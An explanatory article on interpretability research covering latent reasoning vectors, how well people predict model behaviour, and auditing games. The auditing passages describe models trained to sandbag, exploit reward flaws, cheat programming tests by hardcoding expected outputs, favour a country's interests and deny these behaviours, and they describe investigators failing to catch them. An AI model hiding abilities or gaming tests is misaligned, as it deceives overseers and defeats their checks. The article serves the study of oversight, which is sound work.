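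### Recovering whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in arithmetic, where the vectors matter. They took the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens for each vector and worked backwards from the answer. For the team problem, they would look for 8 and 16 before 24, then look further back for the numbers that produce 8 and 16.

In Coconut on GPT-2, the researchers found the standard solution for 54% of correctly answered problems. The figure rose to 65% when they also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let steps use numbers straight from the question. For the other three models, the figure was 65 to 71% when steps could use those numbers and 8 to 17% when they couldn't, because the vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them. Since ten tokens per vector give many chances for a lucky match, the researchers also searched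 for solutions to unrelated problems. They found the best of five unrelated solutions 2 to 8% of the time.

This search requires knowing the solution in advance, which an overseer usually wouldn't. A second method is to guess which calculation could have produced each decoded number, then change the question to test the guess. For instance, if the team recruits 6 people instead of 5, the 8 should become 9. For Coconut on GPT-2, this method gave a confirmed solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

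Confirmed solutions were much rarer for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points, so failing to find one is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model made little difference to CODI's rate of confirmed solutions but lowered Coconut's by up to 49 points.

*Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposed that CODI's vectors alternate between two roles, with even-numbered steps storing numbers and odd-numbered steps calculating with them. Disturbing the numbers did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the calculation steps. Cywinski and colleagues, who found calculation results in the third and fifth vectors, regard the two studies as largely consistent.

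Longer chains are harder to read. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task in which each result depends on the one before:

new result = (old result × next number + 1) mod 50

where "mod 50" means the remainder after dividing by 50. Given 7, 4 and 3, the results are 7, then 7 × 4 + 1 = 29, then 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which leaves 38. On problems with two or three calculations, every intermediate result appeared in the vectors. The last number in the question took a different route. When Liang and Pan corrupted that number and then restored the vectors from a clean run, the answer never recovered, but it did recover when they restored the activation at the position where the model answers.

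With four or more calculations, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't reliably make the earlier ones readable. Liang and Pan have evidence that these results were missing because the model was skipping work, rather than because the lens had failed. Multiplying by 10 in this task leaves only five possible remainders (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of what came before no longer affects the answer. A model can often do well by relying mainly on the last few numbers.

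When the divisor is prime, no multiplication loses information in this way. CODI's accuracy was 91% with a divisor of 48 but 8% with 47. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% and 91%. With a prime divisor, the late intermediate results also disappeared from the readout. CODI had learned to shorten the calculation when that was possible, and it mostly failed otherwise.

### The same readings without the mechanism

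*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the 8 and the 16 show how the model reasons, with the model computing 8, passing it forward as a vector and using it to get 16. The test used control models, which serve the same purpose as the placebo group in a drug trial.

Their main control had Coconut's layout and training schedule, but no vector passed from one silent position to the next. Each position received a fixed token instead, the same for every question, much like the filler numbers that help Astra with mathematics. A second control kept Coconut's feedback but disturbed its training schedule by drawing 30% of the updates from the wrong stage. They also tested ordinary models by adding silent positions that these models had never learned to use. The table gives their results for arithmetic on GPT-2:

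| Model | Silent positions where the lens found a correct intermediate result | Accuracy | Accuracy with silent steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| CODI | 42% | 42% | about 25% |
| Control without feedback | 62% | 26% | 21% |
| Control with disturbed schedule | 42% | 31% | 39% |
| Trained on written reasoning | 28% | 42% | not applicable |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 0.4% | 1% | not applicable |

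The control that passed nothing forward had the most readable intermediate results but was less accurate than Coconut or CODI. On Llama 3.2 1B, the ordinary model without this training showed a correct result at 31% of positions and solved 8% of the problems, while CODI showed one at 30% of positions and solved 45%.

In CODI on GPT-2, the lens found results at 70 to 75% of the even steps and almost none of the odd ones. This alternating pattern wasn't specific to CODI, since a weaker version appeared in the model trained on written reasoning, which had never learned to use silent steps. The pattern broke down in CODI on Llama.

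The apparent parallel search had the same problem. Coconut's creators had pointed out that the probability of the correct path grows with each vector, but it grew just as much in the control without feedback. After four silent steps, the control ranked the correct item first in 97% of puzzles, compared with 93% for Coconut.

Finding the numbers in a model can't show that it reasons by passing them forward if a model that passes nothing forward contains the same numbers. The layers at each silent position can also work directly from the question, and several positions can do this at once. The disturbed Coconut is an even clearer warning, because its silent steps contained plenty of readable results, yet it did better without them.

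The evidence from interventions is much stronger. Removing the silent steps cut Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 36% to 8%, so something in them affects the answer. Aswal and colleagues also pasted the silent steps from one problem into the models' runs on another. In Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, this moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer. The same test had almost no effect on the logic puzzles.

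Cywinski and colleagues' main result still holds for the same reason. They changed the fifth vector and got the predicted answer more often than chance, so the model uses the 16, wherever it came from. Their experiment doesn't show whether the model computed the 16 from the earlier 8 or worked both out from the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's confirmed solutions are weaker evidence that the model uses the decoded numbers, because the researchers changed the question and not the vectors. A new question could change both the decoded number and the answer without the number affecting the answer.

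Aswal and colleagues recommend finding out what affects the answer before trying to interpret anything. They used the training loss to identify the directions that each model's answers were most sensitive to. In arithmetic, CODI on GPT-2 had only about 36 such directions per silent step. Removing them damaged the answers, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Researchers can use this method to find which directions are worth interpreting, but not to learn what they mean.

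### Vectors are not sentences in a different script

Even when the vectors affect the answer, their order can mislead a reader. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one vector at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters. In several of the models, this changed 10 to 20% or more of arithmetic answers, depending on the step. It mostly changed fewer than 10% of answers to common-sense questions.

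They then measured how much changing one step affected each later step. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next one. In the models that reason in vectors, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early vector to the last. Someone who read six decoded vectors as if each followed from the one before could therefore misunderstand the reasoning, even if every number was decoded correctly.

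Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which studied models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that a simple linear formula could turn the latent vectors into close approximations of the hidden states that go with written steps, and they call the vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning.

Their interventions support this less well. When they transplanted all the vectors from one problem into another, only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. Removing every vector changed 10.7% of answers. Small edits to an early vector changed up to 24%, but the researchers had calculated those edits to favour the correct answer. The edits therefore show that the vectors can influence an answer, but they don't measure how much the vectors normally do so.

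### Designs that are meant to stay readable

Developers can also train a model to produce vectors that someone can decode. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one such method, SIM-CoT, which adds a decoder during training that ties each step of vector reasoning to a written step. The method also made the vectors more stable from step to step in both Coconut and CODI.

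Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, have the reasoning model act as its own decoder. It first solves a problem in vectors. It then receives the vectors again, with an instruction to write out the reasoning they contain, but without the question. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

total loss = −(1/*m*) log *p*(answer | question, vectors) − (1/*n*) log *p*(written steps | vectors)

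where *m* and *n* are the numbers of tokens in the answer and in the written steps. The first term rewards vectors that lead to the right answer, and the second rewards vectors from which the model can write the right steps.

Hiding the question forces the decoder to use the vectors, but like an NLA's verbalizer, it may add steps that the vectors don't contain. For example, if the vectors contained only the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and a rough idea of the story, the decoder could work out 8 and 16 on its own.

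The two losses can also depend on different parts of the vectors. The decoder could use one set of directions while another determines the answer, or the model could take the answer mainly from the question. Using one network for both jobs saves memory but doesn't prevent either.

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace vectors with a fixed set of codes, which the model learns to produce like ordinary tokens. To create the codes, they turn written solutions into images, compress the images and sort the results. A separate decoder translates the codes into text. During the final stage of training, a second language model reads the translation and tries to solve the problem, and the reasoning model earns a reward if the answer is correct.

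The reward favours translations that would help a reader. But the second model also sees the question, so it may solve an easy problem despite a poor translation. And even if a translation leads someone else to the answer 24, the reasoning model may have reached it differently.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (October 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its decoder recovered every intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more than for any comparison model. The researchers then made pairs of nearly identical questions that differed in one intermediate value. The decoded reasoning usually showed the new value, and the model's answer agreed with it far more often than in the other models.

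This kind of agreement makes the text useful for predicting answers. To show that the answer depends on the decoded reasoning, a researcher would have to keep the question the same and change the vectors until the decoder produced 20 instead of 16. If the model's answer then changed from 24 to 28, the text would describe something the model uses. If the answer stayed at 24, the text would be a plausible solution to the problem but a poor description of how the model solved it.

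Training can probably strengthen the connection. When Jin and colleagues gave Coconut direct feedback on individual silent steps, it followed their edits to the puzzles more often in the later stages of training. Aswal and colleagues caution that a model may come to depend more on its vectors without reasoning as the written steps describe.

### What small arithmetic models cannot settle

Many of these experiments use GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and the largest models have 8 billion. Even at these sizes, training a model to reason in vectors doesn't always work well. Chang, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, solved 83% of arithmetic problems with written reasoning and 27% when it answered immediately. It solved only 17% when trained as Coconut and 7% when trained as CODI. Because both versions did worse than the model that answered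 immediately, experiments on them can't show whether people could follow a model that reasons well in vectors.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to read from a model's vectors, because the intermediate results are known in advance and many are single tokens that a lens can return whole. For their confirmed solutions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used only 460 problems in which every number was different and fitted into one token. If a model were weighing two interpretations of a contract, researchers would have no such list of results to search for, and several of the intermediate conclusions might need a sentence each.

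The most important limitation is that Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and this training may have made their vectors resemble human steps. Huginn is a partial exception, but the evidence on it comes from a handful of examples and is weak evidence about much larger looped models, such as Astra is reported to be. Cywinski and colleagues expect that a model trained purely by trial and error, with no written reasoning to imitate, could develop stranger representations on which the logit lens works less well. Dilgren and Wiegreffe have the same concern about models that learn to reason in vectors from the start of their training.

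## How well can people predict a model, with and without a view inside it?

A researcher who finds 8 and 16 in a model's vectors learns how the model handled one problem, but may still be unable to predict what it will do with the next. Researchers can easily measure this ability by asking people for predictions, running the model and counting the correct ones. To find out what a view inside adds, they also need to measure how well people predict without one.

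### Judging a model by its past answers

Most people learn what to expect from a model by seeing what it gets right and wrong, then guessing what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses in an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

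For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the participants didn't change their estimate. When they did, they seemed to reason as they would about another person. Mistakes changed their expectations more often than correct answers did. They inferred little about a hard question from a correct answer to an easy one, but they tended to doubt the model on hard questions after it got an easy one wrong.

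This reasoning can mislead because a model's abilities aren't correlated the way a person's are. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do plain arithmetic, but Meta's Llama 2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions but failed a nearly identical one.

A better model can therefore give its users worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who has seen it solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with easy ones and get wrong answers, while users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic.

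To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs fit each model's actual answers:

score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the probability the person gives to a correct answer. α sets how much a wrong answer matters and corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers average the scores and divide by the highest possible average.

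If a model gets one question right and one wrong, and a user is 90% confident in both answers, the result is 0.5 for α = 1 but (0.9 + 99 × 0.1)/100 ≈ 0.11 for α = 99. A user who is only 60% confident in both also gets 0.5 for α = 1, but 0.40 for α = 99. Overconfidence therefore lowers the result sharply when mistakes are weighted heavily.

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, at 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, at 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379. The gap at 99% is small, and the beliefs used to calculate it came from a program that the researchers had trained to imitate the survey answers. The result is stronger evidence that people can trust a capable model too much than that they are safer with a weak one.

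All eight models are old. Current models make far fewer simple mistakes, but their abilities are still uneven. Few people who had seen GPT-6 Astra solve competition mathematics problems without written reasoning would guess that it fails most KenKen puzzles under the same restriction.

The survey showed people only one answer at a time, so it couldn't test whether they improve with practice. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing evidence against it.

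### Expecting a model to choose as people do

Many predictions concern what a model will choose when there is no correct answer. For He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 300 people made nine economic decisions for themselves. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the truth. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had to give its choice as its first token, with no written reasoning. Four of the problems show the pattern:

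| Decision | People's own average | Their average prediction | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen when the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 51 | 49 | 24 |

The researchers measured how far the predictions had moved from human behaviour towards the model's:

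relative accuracy = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

*P* is the average prediction, *Y* is GPT-4o's average choice and *X* is the average human choice. A value of 1 means people predicted the model perfectly, and 0 means they predicted what humans do. For the gift to a stranger, the unrounded figures give 1 − 17.3/(17.3 + 4.4) ≈ 0.20. That was the best of the nine results, and the worst was 0.08.

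People also expected GPT-4o to share their preferences. For every 10 extra tokens people gave away themselves, they predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. The researchers expect this to continue with future models, because people with different preferences will still make different predictions about the same behaviour. When another 300 people predicted the choices of other humans, they relied on their own preferences about as much, but their average predictions were far more accurate than those about GPT-4o.

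Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate. However, they used it only two days a week on average, and the experiment never told them whether their predictions were right. Someone who has studied one model for a year, and checked their guesses along the way, might do much better. There seems to be no published test of such experts' predictions, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on how well people can predict a model from its behaviour alone.

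### Testing whether an explanation helps

Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. An explanation improves simulatability if people predict better with it than without it. In an early test of this, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

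In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples of a network's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new inputs. The student next went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input and the network's decision, and had to predict what the network would do after a change to that input, first without an explanation and then with one. In both tests, the effect of the explanation is

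effect = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Two precautions make the result easier to trust. The explanations never covered the test inputs, since many explanations reveal the network's answer. The test also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect decisions. Otherwise a student could have predicted the film-review network's answer about 81% of the time just by recognising whether a sentence was positive.

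Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple formula that approximates the network near one input, then lists a few words or facts with their weights. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the decision. A third method shows a similar known example, a fourth shows a series of small edits that would reverse the decision, and the fifth combines the other four.

Across 2,166 responses, only two effects were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, from an average of 71%, and similar examples raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from 63%. The combination had no clear effect. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of 5 points. It also made 20 overlapping comparisons, about one of which would normally look significant by chance.

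One failure shows why an accurate explanation may not help people predict a model. The film-review network judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film positive, but judged it negative after an edit that called the film "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" makes the decision positive, so it didn't apply to the edited sentence. LIME gave tiny weights to all three words that changed, so a student who trusted it would have expected the decision to stay the same. With explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. The explanations mostly described what had been enough to produce the original decision, but the students needed to know what that decision depended on.

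Earlier studies had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which highlighting the relevant parts of a picture didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture. In another, people could predict a model's output from certain explanations alone, though an explanation may simply give the answer away.

### Explanations that feel helpful

Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network made its decision. The combined explanation received some of the highest ratings, although it raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the researchers couldn't tell whether higher ratings went with higher accuracy. A developer who asks users whether an explanation is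 clear may therefore learn very little about whether it helps them.

Readers of a chain of thought can be similarly mistaken about what they have understood. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 graduates the written reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on school mathematics problems. For each question, participants saw one marked sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the marked sentence. They also saw how the replacement would begin.

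Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored above 48%. Those who used AI often, already knew about reasoning texts or expected to do well did no better than the others. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. This was far more agreement than chance would produce, but the shared answer was right only about 40% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, individual accuracy was 21%, below chance, which suggests that the text led people towards particular wrong answers.

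In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model took a different next step. Many readers would instead choose the earlier sentence that restates the distances, but the model could presumably still find the distance in the question without it.

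The test measures whether people can tell which sentences influence the next one. This is a narrower skill than predicting the answer, so a reader could fail this question and still know that the model will answer 540 metres. That skill matters when someone reads a chain of thought to learn why a model did something, because the sentence that looks like the reason may have had no effect. People can therefore misidentify causes even when the text is readable, and they may do the same with prose descriptions of activations.

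### Tests of current tools

Researchers have begun to observe people using newer tools. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants in two-hour video sessions spent 30 minutes examining a program that sorts news articles, using a table of features from a sparse autoencoder. They looked for features associated with the label "Sports" and for features associated with mistakes. The researchers left the task open-ended so that people could explore in their own way.

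Such a session can show how people use features and where they get stuck. To show that features improve prediction, researchers would have to compare people's accuracy before and after seeing the features, or compare people who saw them with people who didn't. No one seems to have done this for attribution graphs, lens readings or the prose of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), so whether these tools help people predict a language model has apparently not been tested directly.

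The nearest substitute is the experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders gave an AI agent no help, beyond the transcript, in predicting the effects of edits to a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short computer program and gave the wrong range for a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

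In a typical item, the agent had to predict whether an edit like this one would change the behaviour. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers set the correct answer to "yes" if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and to "no" if it moved the rate by at most 15. The agent could consult a tool up to five times. The result was the same with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after another model was run overnight to improve how the agent used the tools.

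The agent did use what the tools returned. Sometimes a reading revealed a memorised association and led the agent to the right answer. In other cases the reading left out the relevant fact or misled the agent, and these losses cancelled the gains.

This is only indirect evidence about people. Claude Opus 4.8, the main predictor, may already extract nearly everything useful from a transcript, leaving little for a tool to add. A person who gets less from the transcript might gain more from a tool, or might be easier to mislead.

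Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contributed to the best-known successes credited to them, including the Russian replies and the ignored calculator result. They described four such behaviours to Opus without giving the causes, and each time Opus could guess the cause that researchers had found with NLAs. This weakens the case for NLAs as a source of new ideas. However, Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and an investigator with several plausible guesses still has to find out which is right.

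In a further experiment, they trained small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. When they trained a different model on the same data about one of these models, it predicted that model equally well, despite having no access to the other's activations. The improvement therefore seems to have come from examples of behaviour rather than from access to internal states.

Trained explanations were less reliable than trained predictions. When models learned to explain their behaviour in prose, the explanations helped weak AI readers predict what the models would do but misled strong readers, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't occur.

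When someone can reproduce a behaviour, running the experiment is usually easier than reading activations. A full investigation of one behaviour cost $1 to $2. Reading activations matters more when no clean prompt edit exists. For example, a model may have behaved well because it silently suspected a test, and nobody can check this by deleting the suspicion from the prompt. Correctly predicting the effects of prompt edits wouldn't prove that a tool works in such cases, but failing to predict them would be evidence against it.

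### Teams that look for hidden behaviour

An auditing game comes closer to the work of overseeing a model. Researchers train a model to have a secret, and investigators try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and others, three of four human teams detected the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers earned reward. This result doesn't show how much examining the model's internal states helped, because a team could also learn from the model's conversations or its training data.

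Investigators did much worse in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked three or four investigators to say which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their true ability on tests. Two of them were. A second team had prepared all five models to mislead the investigators, who spent a combined 160 hours on the task and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing the three that weren't sandbagging. Flipping a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

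The probes gave better evidence than the conversations. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models. Although the investigators could see inside the models, they had trouble telling which signals to trust because they didn't know what a given reading meant for these particular models.

The investigators then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, and this time they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers could therefore use this training to remove sandbagging without being able to tell which models had it.

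One team and five models are too few to estimate how often people would succeed. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried further methods, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising. But everyone knew the answers by then, which makes finding a method that produces them much easier.

### Evidence that investigators don't use

Human games are also hard to repeat, because people can't play again once they know the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Their 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers had trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked. The investigator ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

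With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised success to between 52% and 58% by having a second AI write many varied prompts and collect the target's replies, without looking inside the model. One such tool made the target write the user's next message. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users it invented claimed to work there. None of the tools that examined or altered activations revealed this behaviour.

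Those internal tools raised average success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

Some tools helped in individual cases. For a model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which had shown features related to government and AI policy. The investigator succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the tools that used varied prompts.

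In other cases, a tool found the right evidence but the investigator didn't recognise it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-contest problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. Evidence in plain English was also misread. Summaries of another model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, and the investigator took this for a tendency to please the user.

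Extra information could also distract the investigator. When it had summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of that questioning pursued ideas from the summaries, so it missed some behaviours that it usually found through conversation. Steering the target towards honesty was even less helpful. Success fell to 22%, because the target often confessed to faults it didn't have.

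Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator achieves with it. They think the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. But the human team in the sandbagging game had a similar problem when its probes pointed to a real sandbagger. Researchers who test a tool only by checking whether the right answer appears somewhere in its output will therefore overestimate how much it helps.

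Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look more useful than they are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves unusual content in a model's activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. An investigator can look for whatever seems out of place, which may be part of why NLAs helped an auditing agent find a planted motive. When ordinary training produces a behaviour, the cause is often a phrase that belongs in the conversation, as "max" and "min" belonged in the computer program. Nothing in the reading looks strange, so the investigator has to work out which of many familiar ideas caused the behaviour.

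## Can people learn ideas from a machine that has no words for them?

People already understand the idea of cheating on a programming test, even if an investigator fails to recognise it in a list of features. But a machine may also rely on ideas that people don't yet have, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued when they called for a new vocabulary. It is hard to tell a new idea from a mistake in a language model, but easier in board games, because programs now play them far better than any person. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a study of Go openings, notes that no human player has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

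### Searching AlphaZero for ideas

The strongest direct test used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned only by playing against itself. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

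AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. The researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position and a worse one that it had also explored. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that was more strongly present along the preferred line:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|

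such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the one after *t* moves of the worse line. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of *v* at zero, though they can't all be zero. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 4, 3) on the worse one. The direction (1, 0, −1) scores 3 − 1 = 2 on the first and 2 − 3 = −1 on the second, so it meets the condition.

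For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, which made them less likely to pick up noise. None of this requires a human label, so the method can find ideas that nobody has named. But it assumes that each idea corresponds to a single direction.

The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training by using positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They searched two late layers of the network, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

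### Which ideas were new and teachable?

Many of the directions represented known ideas or applied to only one position. To find out which could be taught, Schut and colleagues collected positions that illustrated each idea and chose an early version of AlphaZero that matched the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of them. They then trained the early version on the finished program's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

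Pupils that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games learned much less, so the selected examples taught them something that strong play in general did not. After 50 rounds of practice on the selected examples, pupils reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

For novelty, the researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main directions from each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each candidate *v* from *k* directions of either kind:

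novelty = error with *k* human directions − error with *k* AlphaZero directions

If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty score would be 0.2. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the idea better than human games do, as measured with AlphaZero's own network. It doesn't prove that no person ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that an idea may be closely related to known ones and new only in the kind of position where it applies.

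### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four of the surviving ideas, and no two grandmasters had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per idea. They then saw those puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per idea. They never saw a name or description of an idea, or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

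| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.) Together, the players went from 25% correct to about 46%. They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, did the same on three and got worse on two.

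The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but any whole-number changes that fit these counts would give a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, the gain would be larger than chance alone would usually produce, though less certain than the paper suggests.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from an easier second set. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with champions, who routinely look for unobvious ideas, but they can't say how much it contributed. They could have tested for this by showing other players AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about unrelated ideas, much as they had trained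 some of the student networks on random positions. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

The scoring could also miss partial understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one.

### What the players could explain

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced.

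Players could follow plans like this once they saw them. One explained how a quiet queen move in another puzzle protected a pawn and prepared a later advance, which the player called "not natural". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before seeing AlphaZero's moves, then solved two of the four new ones afterwards. Others called the plans "clever" or hard to spot.

These comments explain individual positions but not the idea that connects them. Schut and colleagues say the idea uses the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's pieces and prevent counterplay, but this description would fit a great many chess plans. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles share. They also calculated how the idea relates to concepts that people had already labelled, and found a link to gaining space on the board.

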